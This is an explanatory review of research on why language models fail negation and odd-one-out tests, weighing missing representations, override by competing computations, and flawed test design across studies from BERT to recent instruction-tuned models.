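# Why language models fail negation and odd-one-out tests: missing representations or faulty tests

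## The tests and three explanations for failing them

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. Researchers use small, controlled tests to find out what these models learn about meaning. In a negation test, the model has to respond correctly to "not" or a similar word. In an odd-one-out test, it has to find what is out of place. For years, models have often scored badly on both kinds of test, and researchers disagree about why.

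BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, predicts missing words in sentences. When Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, gave it "A robin is not a ___", the two words it rated most likely were "robin" and "bird". Recent models make similar mistakes. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight of them, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had correctly answered the same question without "not", it repeated that answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

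BERT may well not know what "not" means, which is the obvious explanation. But it would also produce the same two words if it registered the negation and the association between "robin" and "bird" outweighed it. The sentence is also strange to complete, because nearly every noun in English makes it true and a competent reader has no reason to choose a particular one.

People failed the odd-one-out item. In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) altered ordinary sentences by swapping one noun or verb for another. In one sentence, they replaced "undermine" with "reunite" to give "I didn't come here to reunite you". Human judges found the sentence acceptable, which counts as an error, but this doesn't show that they lack the concept of reuniting. A neural network with random weights, working from ready-made word vectors, correctly labelled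 the sentence altered, though it gave that label to 83% of the sentences in that comparison and so was bound to catch many altered ones.

A wrong answer, then, does not show why the model failed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) makes the general point that tests of behaviour can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one. Verifying that a capability is missing requires examining what happens between the input and the output.

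### From text to logits

These models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. According to *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "preposterous" might become "prepo", "ster" and "ous". The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, usually between 10 and 100 of them. In each layer, several attention "heads" move information between positions in the text, each with its own pattern of which positions to draw on. A small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then reworks the vector at each position separately. The numbers the model computes along the way are called its activations.

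Each layer adds to the vector it receives rather than overwriting it. The vector at any layer is therefore the original token vector plus everything the attention parts and MLPs have added so far, a running total that Barez and colleagues and others call the residual stream. This matters for negation because contributions can cancel. One layer may add something that makes "bird" more likely and a later layer something that makes it less likely, and the output reflects only the total.

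The model converts its final vector into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The difference between two logits therefore determines the ratio of the two probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and one whose logit is 3 higher is about 20 times as probable. When researchers write that a model "prefers" one word to another, they usually mean only that it gives that word a higher probability.

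Transformers come in two main types. Masked models, such as BERT and its close relative RoBERTa, learn to predict randomly hidden tokens from the text on both sides. Left-to-right models, such as GPT and Llama, predict each token only from the tokens before it. In a left-to-right model, the vector at "robin" is therefore the same whether or not a "not" comes later, and the model can process the negation only at "not" or after it. In BERT, the vector at any position can reflect the negation, so researchers have to look for signs of it in different places in the two types.

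### Reading the output and reading the activations

"Probe" is a loose word for any test meant to reveal what a model knows or encodes, and it covers two quite different procedures.

Behavioural tests, such as Ettinger's gap sentence and the question about Spain, are based on the model's own output. The better ones use minimal pairs, two inputs that differ only in the feature being tested, so any change in the output must come from that feature.

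Researchers can instead train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024), in *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, collected 40,000 English sentences with exactly one "not" and 40,000 with none. From each they picked one token at random, excluding "not" itself and giveaways such as the "don" of "don't", and recorded the activations that BERT or RoBERTa computed for it. They froze the model and trained the probe to predict from those activations alone whether the sentence contained "not". On new sentences it was right 72% to 77% of the time, where guessing gets 50%, so the activations for other words do carry some information about whether "not" is present.

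The two procedures can disagree about the same model because, as Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, the researcher trains the classifier separately, after the model is finished. The classifier's success therefore shows that the information is in the activations, but not that the model uses it. A poor score is also ambiguous, because the classifier itself may be weak. The "reunite" item is from a test of this second kind, in which a separate classifier had to detect whether a word was out of place from the network's vector for the sentence.

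### What the tests demand

Some negation tests have the model fill a gap or answer a question. Others have it judge whether one sentence follows from another, or choose the document that matches a query containing "not". These tasks require different things of a model. To answer the question about Spain, it has to reject "Madrid" and also supply another answer of the right kind. Yoon and colleagues found that supplying the right kind of answer was easier than rejecting the original one. When a model did change its answer, the new answer belonged to the right category (a city for a city) 87% to 98% of the time.

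The tests also cover only some forms of negation. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, compiled 214 English negation cues. Only 36 are single words like "not" or "forbid", 11 are phrases such as "no longer", and 167 are words with a negative prefix or suffix, such as "unable". Most research has studied only a few frequent single words, so findings about negation are usually based on "not" and "never".

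Noticing the word "not" is a separate task from working out what the phrase around it means, and many disputes in this field come from confusing the two. Noticing the cue is easy. Tan and Blanco found their cues by matching words against a list, and they point out that traditional machine learning with simple word features already scores 91 out of 100 at detecting them. The hard part is composition, which means combining "not" with whatever it negates.

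*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains why negation is harder for a model than recalling a fact. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the words "Colosseum" and "country" each independently make "Italy" more likely, and the model can add their effects together. Adding does not work for "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". "Not" can attach to any concept, so by itself it makes no particular answer more likely, and "amphibian" by itself makes the wrong answer "frog" more likely, so the model has to combine the two words into something new.

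Zhou and colleagues also found the two steps at different depths in Llama 3.1 8B, a left-to-right model from Meta. By the fourth layer, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the activations at the negated word whether "not" preceded it. Signs of the composed meaning, such as a push towards "solid" after "not gas", peaked around layer 14. Kletz and colleagues' trained probe, which detects "not" in BERT's activations, therefore doesn't show that BERT can compose the negated meaning that Ettinger's robin sentence requires.

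"Odd-one-out" is similarly ambiguous because it names two tasks. In one, the test-taker sees a sentence and has to say whether someone has replaced a word in it, as with "reunite", which requires comparing a word with its context. In the other, the test-taker sees a set, such as salmon, trout, heron and cod, and has to pick the item that does not belong by working out what the others have in common. A model could pass either task and fail the other.

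### Three explanations

The first possible explanation is a representation gap, meaning that the model does not encode the distinction being tested. For negation, the model might not encode "not" at all, or it might encode the word but fail to combine it with the meaning of the rest of the sentence. Ettinger leans towards this kind of explanation. Training rewards a model for using whatever cues best predict the next word, and "not" often does little to narrow down what comes next.

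Override is the view that the model encodes the distinction, but other computations outweigh it before the output. Transformers add together the outputs of their components, so the middle layers could represent "not an amphibian" and favour "mammal", while other components favour "frog" more strongly.

The remaining possibility is a test artefact, a score that comes from the test's design, scoring or readout. Kletz and colleagues describe a possible example. Ettinger and others used bare factual sentences and concluded that models largely ignore negation. In 2022, Gubelmann and Handschuh put a sentence of context first, so that the negation ruled out one particular word, and concluded that models of the same kind are sensitive to negation. Artefacts can also raise scores, as the random network's success with "reunite" shows.

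Researchers can use four kinds of evidence to tell the three explanations apart. The first is accuracy, the share of items on which the model's final preference is right. The second is sensitivity, the share of minimal pairs in which adding the negation moves the preference in the right direction, even if the answer stays wrong. For example, if "frog" leads "mammal" by 5 logits in the affirmative sentence and by 1 in the negated one (invented numbers), the model still fails the negated item but counts as sensitive. The third kind of evidence is trained probes, and the fourth is intervention, in which researchers change activations during a run and watch the output. For instance, Yoon and colleagues subtracted the average effect of negation from the activations of Google's Gemma 3 12B at the last token of the prompt. The model went back to its original answer in up to 48.6% of the cases where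 it had given a suitable alternative, so it was using what they removed.

| | Accuracy on negated items | Sensitivity | Trained probes | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation gap | Low, however one words the item | Near chance, or high only because "not" blurs the preference | May detect "not", but do no better on the meaning of the phrase than with an untrained model | No component whose removal lets a right answer through |
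| Override | Low, and lowest where the affirmative answer has most support | High | Succeed on the meaning of the phrase | Weakening the competing components, or boosting the negation, raises accuracy |
| Test artefact | Changes with the wording or scoring, while the model stays the same | Often high when accuracy is low | Succeed, unless the probe's own data are faulty | Bring less improvement than repairing the test |

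No single column is enough to decide between the explanations. On Zhou and colleagues' prompts, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right one of two answers in 95.2% of affirmative sentences and 50.5% of negated ones, with a sensitivity of 97.4%. If the model had ignored "not", it would have made the same choice both times and scored only 4.8% on the negated sentences. This rules out a total gap, at least for this model and these prompts, but not a gap in composition. If "not" merely erased the model's preference and left it choosing at random, accuracy on negated sentences would be near 50%, and sensitivity would be near 95% because the affirmative answer's lead would shrink in almost every pair. Those are close to the real figures. High sensitivity is therefore good evidence that the cue has an effect, but weaker evidence than it looks that the model has worked out what the phrase means. The evidence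 for override has to come mainly from the last two columns.

The explanations do not exclude one another. A single test can contain both faulty and sound items, and what is true of BERT may be false of a model from 2026. The explanations can also mix within one answer. Yoon and colleagues found that the machinery for negation was still active when models failed, but weaker. One attention head in Gemma 3 12B that helps to retrieve the original answer cut its attention to the relevant words (such as "Spain") from 36% to 9% in successful cases, and from 38% to 17% in failures. That looks like override, but the model also did not seem to work out which answer it had to exclude. It damped the original answer and promoted a substitute from the right category, which was much the same for every question that asked for, say, a city. It failed more often when that substitute was the answer it should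 have rejected. This part is closer to a gap, because the model represents "not" but perhaps has no representation of "anything but Madrid". When the researchers strengthened the negation machinery in the failed cases, the model still repeated its original answer in 57.6% of them.

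## The case that models do not represent negation

The argument for a representation gap starts with Ettinger's point that "not" often gives a model little help in predicting the next word. Negating a phrase also has little effect on the surrounding text. Reviewers go on to discuss the service and the bill whether they wrote that the soup was good or not good. A model that learns from context therefore gets similar evidence about "good" and "not good". Similar contexts correctly suggest that "trout" and "salmon" have similar meanings, but they are misleading for a phrase and its negation.

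The problem is worse because people usually deny things that somebody might believe. They write that a whale is not a fish, but hardly ever that a whale is not a bicycle. The word after "not" is therefore often one the subject already suggests, so a model that ignores "not" and predicts "fish" will do quite well.

Negated sentences are also less common than affirmative ones. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, suspect that this helps to explain the failures they found. Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error. Suppose one sentence in a hundred contains a negation, and ignoring it adds 0.5 to the error on that sentence. The average error then rises by only 0.005, and the model can usually reduce it more by learning other things. Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, suggest that models therefore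 neglect negated sentences at first and improve on them only after learning most of the common ones.

Researchers tested whether the rarity of negation explains the failure by giving GPT-2 models of several sizes extra training. To each training sentence they added either "This does suggest it is good" (or "bad") or, in a small share of cases, a version with "does not suggest". When one sentence in 10,000 had the negated version, larger models completed negated sentences worse than smaller ones. At one in 100, larger models did better. So rarity alone can produce the failure, at least in an artificial setting with only two possible answers, and fairly little exposure repairs it. This supports a mild version of the distributional argument, that models learn negation slowly from ordinary text. A stronger version is that they would never learn it from ordinary text, however much they saw.

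### Early results with BERT

Ettinger took the robin sentences from a 1983 experiment by Fischler and colleagues, who had measured people's N400, an electrical response in the brain about 400 milliseconds after a word that reflects how expected the word was. The N400 also did not reflect the negation. After "A robin is not a", it indicated that "bird" was more expected than "tree". Ettinger used the experiment's 18 subject nouns and 9 categories to build 72 items. Each noun appeared in an affirmative and a negated sentence, each with a true and a false ending.

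Ettinger tested two sizes of BERT, with 110 million and 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Both models gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one in every affirmative sentence, but in none of the negated sentences. Ignorance of the categories cannot explain the failures on negated sentences, because both models ranked the right category among their top five words for every affirmative sentence.

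BERT did respond to other small words. After "A hammer is an", the larger BERT's top words were "object", "instrument" and "axe", and almost all of its suggestions began with a vowel. The same three words came top after "A hammer is not an". The distributional argument predicts this difference, because "an" rules out most of the vocabulary and "not" rules out very little, so attending to "an" improves predictions much more.

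The result changed with more natural sentences. Ettinger added 64 items based on 16 sentence frames from a 2008 study by Nieuwland and Kuperberg. Some were sentences a person might say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting is (not) very", with "difficult" and "easy" as endings. Others were less natural, such as "Vitamins and proteins are (not) very", with "good" and "bad".

| | Natural, affirmative | Natural, negated | Less natural, affirmative | Less natural, negated |
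|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT | 62.5% | 87.5% | 75% | 0% |
| Larger BERT | 75% | 100% | 75% | 0% |

The percentages show how often each model gave the true ending the higher probability. Each comes from only about eight comparisons, but the results on natural sentences still rule out the simplest gap, which is that the larger BERT ignores "not". A model that did so would make the same choice in both versions of a sentence, so its two scores would add up to 100%, while the larger BERT's add up to 175%.

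Ettinger thinks BERT did better on these sentences because similar statements are more common in its training text, not because they are natural. On that view, BERT may have learned which words tend to follow "isn't very" without learning what the phrase means. BERT's other completions fit this explanation. For example, the larger BERT gave "romantic" as a completion after both "is very" and "isn't very" when the sentence described a fast food dinner on a first date.

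Kassner and Schütze tested negation on a much larger scale, adding "not" or a similar word to fill-in-the-blank sentences for 42,867 facts. The larger BERT ranked "fly" first in both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___", and gave it a higher probability in the negated sentence. They concluded that models mostly ignore negation and fill the blank with whatever word is associated with the subject.

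Their figures are more mixed. In the largest group, of 20,006 facts, adding "not" changed the larger BERT's top answer in 55% of cases. After "Lexus is not owned by", for example, it replaced "Toyota" with "Ferrari". BERT's ranking of its whole vocabulary supports their conclusion better. In most groups of facts, adding "not" changed that ranking less than replacing the subject with another, such as Einstein with Newton.

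They also trained a BERT from scratch on an invented language in which half the sentences were negative. The language had 200 subjects, in groups that shared the same properties, and ten pairs of opposite adjectives. If a subject was good, "is good" and "is not bad" were both true of it. For 70% of the subjects, the training data included both kinds of sentence. For the rest, it included only one kind, and the model had to complete the other. The model was right about 90% of the time on sentences in the training data and 20% on those left out.

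This result supports the stronger version of the distributional argument, because rarity cannot explain it. However, the model did just as badly on unseen affirmative sentences as on unseen negated ones. It seems to have failed to learn the link between opposites in either direction, which is a wider problem than failing to understand "not". When Kassner and Schütze trained BERT further to label these sentences true or false, it labelled every unseen one correctly. A transformer can therefore represent the distinction when trained to, but the extra training may have either created that ability or used one it already had.

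### Larger models did worse

BERT is tiny by later standards, but for a few years researchers found that the problem got worse with larger models.

Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, reversed the instructions for nine datasets, for instance from "Generate the correct answer" to "Generate the incorrect answer". Their "negated" prompts use words like "incorrect" and "unnatural", not an added "not". They tested versions of GPT-3 from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Larger versions did better on the original instructions and worse on the reversed ones, and the average of the two stayed near 50%.

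A model that ignored the reversal would produce this pattern, scoring, say, 80% on one task and 20% on the other, for an average of 50%. Three 13-year-olds who answered a sample of the items averaged 31.3 points higher than the best method. When Jang and colleagues trained models on reversed instructions, scores on those rose but scores on the originals fell, and the average again stayed near 50%. The models had apparently learned to give wrong answers without learning to tell the two instructions apart.

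In *Rarely a problem?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2022) tested 22 models on sentences with "few", such as "few children like toys". They reported a similar trend, with larger models generally doing worse.

*Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) tested open models of up to 6.7 billion parameters on gap sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ___". It measured how much of the probability on a model's top answers went to listed wrong answers, such as "painkiller" and "drug". The smallest model reported, with 125 million parameters, did best, and performance worsened with size, though even the larger models put less than 15% of that probability on the listed words. But this measure rewards ignorance, because a model that has never learned that ibuprofen is a painkiller is unlikely to answer "painkiller" whether or not the sentence is negated.

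Their test of opposites avoids this problem. When they asked whether pairs like "bad" and "good" were antonyms or synonyms, the models were right about half the time, no better than chance. This fits the distributional argument well, since opposites also appear in similar contexts. Yet a 6-billion-parameter model completed "Greed is an antonym of" with "altruism" and "self-sacrifice", so it had learned something about opposites that the two-way question did not reveal.

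The most closely studied case is NeQA, a set of two-choice questions such as "Pushing on a pedal isn't an example of?", with the choices "speed" and "force". It won a prize in a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, *Inverse Scaling*, 2023). Some of its questions are odd, but people agreed with the intended answers to 98% of the questions sampled. McKenzie and colleagues think NeQA misleads models because it contains an easier task, answering the question as if "not" were absent.

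Zhang and colleagues, who created NeQA, found that accuracy fell from 54% for the second-smallest GPT-3 model to 33% for the largest. Guessing gets 50%, so the largest model was fairly consistently choosing the answer to the original question, without the negation. The decline would probably have been smaller on a random sample, because the researchers drew their 100 test questions from groups where larger models clearly did better on the original questions.

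### How two improving skills produce a U

In some newer models, accuracy on NeQA fell with size and then rose again. Zhang and colleagues explain this U-shaped curve with two skills. The first is answering the original questions, with accuracy *t*₁, which improves fairly steadily as models grow. The second is telling negated questions from original ones, with accuracy *t*₂, which stays near 50% for a while and then jumps. They convert *t*₂ into a score that runs from 0 to 1:

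*s* = (*t*₂ − 0.5) / 0.5

This stands for the probability that a model treats a negated question differently from the original. Accuracy on the negated questions is then:

*t* = *t*₁*s* + (1 − *t*₁)(1 − *s*)

The two terms are the two ways of being right. A model can know the original answer and switch away from it, or it can get the original wrong and fail to switch. The same formula can also take this form:

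*t* − 0.5 = ½(2*t*₁ − 1)(2*s* − 1)

Suppose a model does better than chance on the original questions. When *s* is below one half, the last bracket is negative, so the higher the model's accuracy on the original questions, the further its accuracy on negated questions falls below 50%. When *s* is above one half, higher accuracy on the original questions raises accuracy on the negated ones. A small model therefore scores about 50% on negated questions because it gets few of the original questions right beyond chance. A medium one scores lower because it gets the original questions right but does not switch its answers when they are negated, and a large one scores higher because it gets them right and switches.

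Zhang and colleagues measured both skills in a later family of GPT-3 models, the "Text Series", so we can compare the formula with the actual scores. The fourth column below shows the result of applying the formula to the second and third columns.

| Model | Original questions | Telling negated from original | Negated questions, by the formula | Negated questions, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
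| babbage | 47% | 49% | 53% | 53% |
| curie | 51% | 50% | 49% | 48% |
| davinci | 88% | 51% | 14% | 31% |
| davinci-v2 | 94% | 95% | 85% | 56% |
| davinci-v3 | 95% | 99% | 93% | 71% |

The formula gets the shape of the trend right but misses the scores of the three strongest models by a wide margin. Zhang and colleagues meant it to explain trends, not to predict exact scores, but the size of the error for davinci-v2 is still informative. This model answered 94% of the original questions correctly and nearly always detected whether a question contained a negation, yet it got only 56% of the negated questions right. Those two abilities were evidently not enough. Perhaps the model could not combine them, which would be a gap in composition, or perhaps it did combine them but the original answer still outweighed the correct one.

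The same model scored 98% when the prompt included examples with written-out reasoning. So it could use the negation when it worked through the question in steps, although the examples may also have shown it what to do.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found the same curve with Google's PaLM models, which had up to 540 billion parameters. As the models grew, accuracy on the contest's negation questions fell and then recovered, but only to about chance. When the models wrote out their reasoning, accuracy rose steadily with size. *NegVQA* (2025) also reports a U-shaped curve, across 20 models that answer questions about images.

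### What changed with instruction tuning

The results from BERT, GPT-3 and PaLM are now mostly of historical interest, because those models were trained largely or entirely to predict text. Later models also go through instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good responses. Truong and colleagues found that only the latest instruction-tuned models beat chance on tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

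The improvement did not come immediately, however. Jang and colleagues found that InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, did slightly better on reversed instructions but still got worse as it got larger. Zhang and colleagues found that the original davinci scored 33% on negated questions, while the first Text Series davinci, which had extra training of this kind, scored 31%, and only its successors improved. The content of the extra training may matter a good deal, or the later models may have improved for some other reason.

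Some evidence suggests that later training changes more than a model's style of answering. In *NegNLI-BR*, a set of tests in Brazilian Portuguese, Westhelle and Moreira (2026) found that training after the initial text-prediction stage generally made models' internal representations more sensitive to negation.

### Negation blindness

When a model gets a negated question wrong, it may not know the underlying fact. In *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* (EMNLP 2025), Kim, Koo and Lim account for this by testing questions in pairs. They count "negation blindness" only when a model answers the affirmative question correctly and then gives the same answer to the negated one. For example, Mistral 7B answered "Jimi Hendrix" both when asked who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967 and when asked who did not.

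They took trivia questions from TriviaQA and supplied a passage to answer them from, so the models did not have to rely on memory. They asked each question in four formats. The table gives cases of negation blindness as a share of all question pairs.

| Model | Yes or no | Multiple choice | Fill the gap | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31% | 36% | 49% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 68% | 49% | 34% |
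| Mistral 7B | 32% | 67% | 43% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 50% | 34% | 53% | 26% |

These figures slightly understate the problem because the total includes questions that the models got wrong even without the negation. When the models answered the affirmative question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated version 31% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and format.

This is a high failure rate, but it does not suggest that the models had no representation of "not". Models without one would have repeated nearly all of their correct answers. The format should not have mattered much either, yet Llama's rate was twice as high for multiple choice as for free answers. Some of that difference may come from the stilted wording of the yes-or-no items, such as "Did {not Jimi Hendrix} set fire to his guitar".

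By this time, larger models were doing better. In multiple choice, the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, had a rate 37 points lower than the 8-billion one. Reasoning also helped. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 examples of extended reasoning, and its rate for free answers fell from 47% to 17%. Reasoning at length probably gave the model more chances to use what it had already learned, since so few examples seem unlikely to have taught it the meaning of "not" from scratch. In one transcript, it first overlooked the negation and then corrected itself.

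The models repeated themselves more often when the correct answer was more popular, as measured by Wikipedia page views. For Llama 3.1, the difference between the least and most popular quarters of answers was about 31 points. If a model did not represent "not", the answer's popularity should make little difference once the model had found it. Kim and colleagues suggest that models form shortcuts to popular answers, which sounds more like override.

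OpenAI's o1, the newest model in their experiments, had a rate of 35% for free answers, compared with 43% for GPT-3.5. In 2026, Yoon and colleagues found that production models still repeated the original answer.

### Why a wrong answer fits both a gap and an override

All of these results except Westhelle and Moreira's are behavioural, and even the most extreme is compatible with override. Suppose that BERT's logit for "bird" is 9 higher than its logit for "tree" after "A robin is a", and 4 higher after "A robin is not a" (again, invented numbers). BERT would then score 0% on the negated sentences, as Ettinger found, even though "not" had made "bird" about 150 times less likely relative to "tree". Ettinger's percentages depend only on which ending BERT ranked higher, so they would be the same if "not" had no effect.

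Inverse scaling is ambiguous for the same reason. A larger model may associate "robin" with "bird" more strongly, and that association could outweigh the negation signal and lower accuracy even if the signal had stayed the same or grown somewhat.

BERT succeeded on natural sentences, and many answers changed in Kim and colleagues' tests, so it is unlikely that these models generally fail to register "not". They may still fail to combine it with the rest of the sentence, but it is impossible to tell from the output alone whether they do, or whether they represent the negation correctly and something else overrides it.

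## The case that negation tests are badly designed

A model can also fail a negation test because the test is unfair. Critics have alleged five faults in these tests. Most would make models look worse than they are, but some tests have made models look better than they are, and correcting a fault has not always raised their scores.

### Too many right answers

Few words sensibly complete "A robin is a ___", but thousands truthfully complete "A robin is not a ___". Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2023), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, point out that this counts against a model when researchers look only at its top prediction. These invented probabilities show why:

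| Ending | After "A robin is a" | After "A robin is not a" |
|---|---|---|
| bird | 80% | 4% |
| songbird | 12% | 1% |
| fish | 0.1% | 3% |
| mammal | 0.1% | 3% |
| tree | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| thousands of other words | 7.7% | 88.5% |

Suppose all the other words make the negated sentence true. The model then puts 95% of its probability on true endings, so if it picked a word at random according to these probabilities, it would be right 19 times out of 20. But that 95% is spread over thousands of words, none of which has more than 3%. "Bird" has the highest probability, at 4%, so a test that scores only the top word marks the model wrong.

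Comparing just two endings, as Ettinger did, does not fully solve the problem. "Tree" is less likely than "bird" here because the probability of a true ending is split among everything a robin isn't. The negation makes "bird" only 8 times as likely as "tree", down from 800 times, but the model still gets the item wrong. A fairer score would compare the total probability of all the true endings with that of all the false ones.

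People also have difficulty predicting how a negated sentence will end. Haase, Spychalska and Werning (2019), in *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge*, note that someone who reads "George Clooney is not" may be unable to anticipate anything. A person can decline to guess, but Kassner and Schütze acknowledge that their test didn't give models that option.

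Still, a difference in the number of possible answers cannot explain failures on fixed-choice questions. A yes-or-no question has two possible answers with or without "not", and Kim and colleagues found negation blindness in 31% to 50% of their yes-or-no pairs. Even when Zhou and colleagues accepted several right answers for each prompt, models were much less accurate on negated prompts than on affirmative ones.

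Yoon and colleagues counted any change of answer as a success, so "Paris" and "Lisbon" would both count as correct for the question about Spain. However, a model could still divide its probability among the alternatives, leaving "Madrid" first with only a small share. This is probably less of a problem in practice, because the models tended to favour one particular substitute.

### Facts that compete with the sentence

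A model that has learned that robins are birds may complete "A robin is not a" with "bird". Kletz and colleagues suggest that the stored fact may take precedence over the negation. Strictly, this would be override rather than a test artefact, since the sentence is clear and the model gets it wrong. But to test whether a model can process "not" at all, researchers need sentences in which no stored fact favours the wrong answer.

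Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) argue in *Context Matters* that "Birds cannot fly" is not always a mistake, because someone looking at ostriches might well say it. People read the sentence against a default background, something like a school biology lesson, and Gubelmann and Handschuh suspect that models fail to identify which background applies. They therefore put the background into the text. One item begins "Jessica is an architect who doesn't like to sail" and continues "However, she does like to". General knowledge can't settle what Jessica likes, and the text rules out only the verb "sail".

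They also made the wrong answer one that the model was already likely to give. For each name and profession, they had the model complete a sentence such as "Jessica is a printer and she likes to ___". They then used its top-ranked verb, or one from further down its list, as the activity that Jessica dislikes. With 200 names, 91 professions and 43 sentence patterns, they produced about 12 million test sentences across all the models.

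The best model was the larger RoBERTa after extra training on 315,000 Wikipedia sentences. It repeated the verb in about 52% of the affirmative items and 8% of the negated ones. When the researchers inserted a misleading sentence such as "Of course, many people like to sail", it still gave the forbidden verb in no more than 12% of cases, although an irrelevant remark about Tuesday and the sunshine raised this to 30%. When the second sentence was about somebody else who did not share the dislike, the RoBERTa models repeated the verb about 86% of the time. Gubelmann and Handschuh concluded that all but two of their models were clearly sensitive to negation and that the best one understood it.

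Errors were much more common when the forbidden verb was one the model already rated as likely. After the same extra training, the larger BERT repeated the forbidden verb in almost 40% of negated items when that verb was its top prediction, but in only about 2% when the verb ranked lower. So even without a stored fact about Jessica, the model's prior predictions competed with the negation.

Kletz and colleagues repeated part of the experiment and found two problems. One was that the affirmative and negated items differed in more than the negation. An affirmative item might say that Jessica "tries to" sail as often as possible and continue with "So, she really does like to", while a negated item continued with "However". These words are clues to whether the verb should be repeated. When "So" and "However" were removed, the larger BERT wrongly repeated the verb in 3.3% of negated items that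 ended "she likes to", but in 96.3% of those that ended "she really does like to".

Models also got credit for avoiding a verb they would have avoided anyway. In one affirmative pattern, the larger RoBERTa repeated the verb only 31.8% of the time. If it also avoids the verb after a negation, that is poor evidence that it understood the negation.

Their replacement, the Self-Contained Neg Test, fixes both. Each item has an affirmative version, such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ___". Kletz and colleagues kept an item for a given model only if the model repeated the verb in the gap. They kept this one for both BERT models, which answered "smoke", and dropped it for the two RoBERTa models, which answered "dance" and "chat". Every model therefore repeats the verb in all of its affirmative items, of which it has at least 107,000. The researchers then change one thing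 at a time. The table shows how often each change made a model give a different verb.

| Change to the text | Does it rule out the verb? | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT | Smaller RoBERTa | Larger RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She isn't happy to" | Yes | 3.6% | 44.7% | 27.7% | 64.7% |
| "who doesn't like to" | Yes | 1.2% | 16.5% | 66.9% | 82.8% |
| Both negations | No | 1.5% | 9.7% | 12.1% | 43.5% |
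| "She is very happy to" | No | 25.5% | 42.9% | 23.3% | 26.0% |

The last row matters most because it controls for the effect of adding any word. The smaller BERT changed its answer far more often for "very" than for a negation. The larger BERT changed its answer about as often for "very" as for "isn't", so its 44.7% may reflect a reaction to an extra word rather than a fair grasp of negation.

The larger RoBERTa did much better, and another check supports its result. Kletz and colleagues replaced "she" in the second sentence with a name. When the name matched the one in the first sentence, the two single negations changed the answer in 28.9% and 64.1% of cases. When the name was different, neither changed it in more than 12.1%. The model was therefore responding to whether the negation concerned the same person, not just to the presence of "n't". The smaller RoBERTa failed this check. Its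 figures with the repeated name fell to 3.9% and 12.6%, and the researchers could not tell whether it had misread the negation or taken the two mentions for different people.

Even the larger RoBERTa gave the forbidden verb in 35% of cases after one negation and 17% after the other. These errors still don't show that the model lacks a representation of negation. The test prevents stored facts from interfering with the answer, but it introduces another source of interference, since the model has just read the forbidden verb and the researchers chose items on which it tends to copy. The test also works only with masked models, so it cannot settle the question for GPT or Claude.

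### Denials that nobody would make

People mostly deny things that somebody might believe, so "A robin is not a tree" is an odd thing to say, even though it is true. A model that has learned to predict what people write could reasonably assign a higher probability to the false "A robin is not a bird". Human readers show a similar pattern.

In *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983) showed people sentences such as "A sparrow is not a vehicle" a piece at a time and had them press a button for true or false. Participants had less than a second to decide, according to *Dogs Cannot Bark*. The N400, a brain response that is larger for less expected words, depended on whether the two nouns went together, not on whether the sentence was true. Fischler and colleagues concluded that people first understand "A sparrow is a vehicle" and only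 then deal with the negation.

Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, suspected that the odd sentences were responsible. They wrote 320 sets of sentences and had 30 students rate each sentence for truth and naturalness. They kept the 120 sets with the most natural true denials and the 120 with the least natural. The natural denials, such as "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous", averaged 3.9 out of 5 for naturalness, while the unnatural ones, such as "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous", averaged 1.9. Both kinds scored above 4.5 for truth.

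The researchers then recorded the N400 of 24 people who simply read the sentences. When the denials were natural, false words produced a larger response than true ones, just as in affirmative sentences. When the denials were unnatural, the two responses were similar. So the brain can take negation into account within about 400 milliseconds, at least when the denial has a point.

BERT's results on the sentences that Ettinger took from this study roughly resemble the human results. BERT did well on the sentences where the N400 differed between true and false versions, and failed on those where it did not. The match is not exact, because BERT always gave the false word a higher probability in the unnatural denials, while the N400 showed no clear difference between the true and false words.

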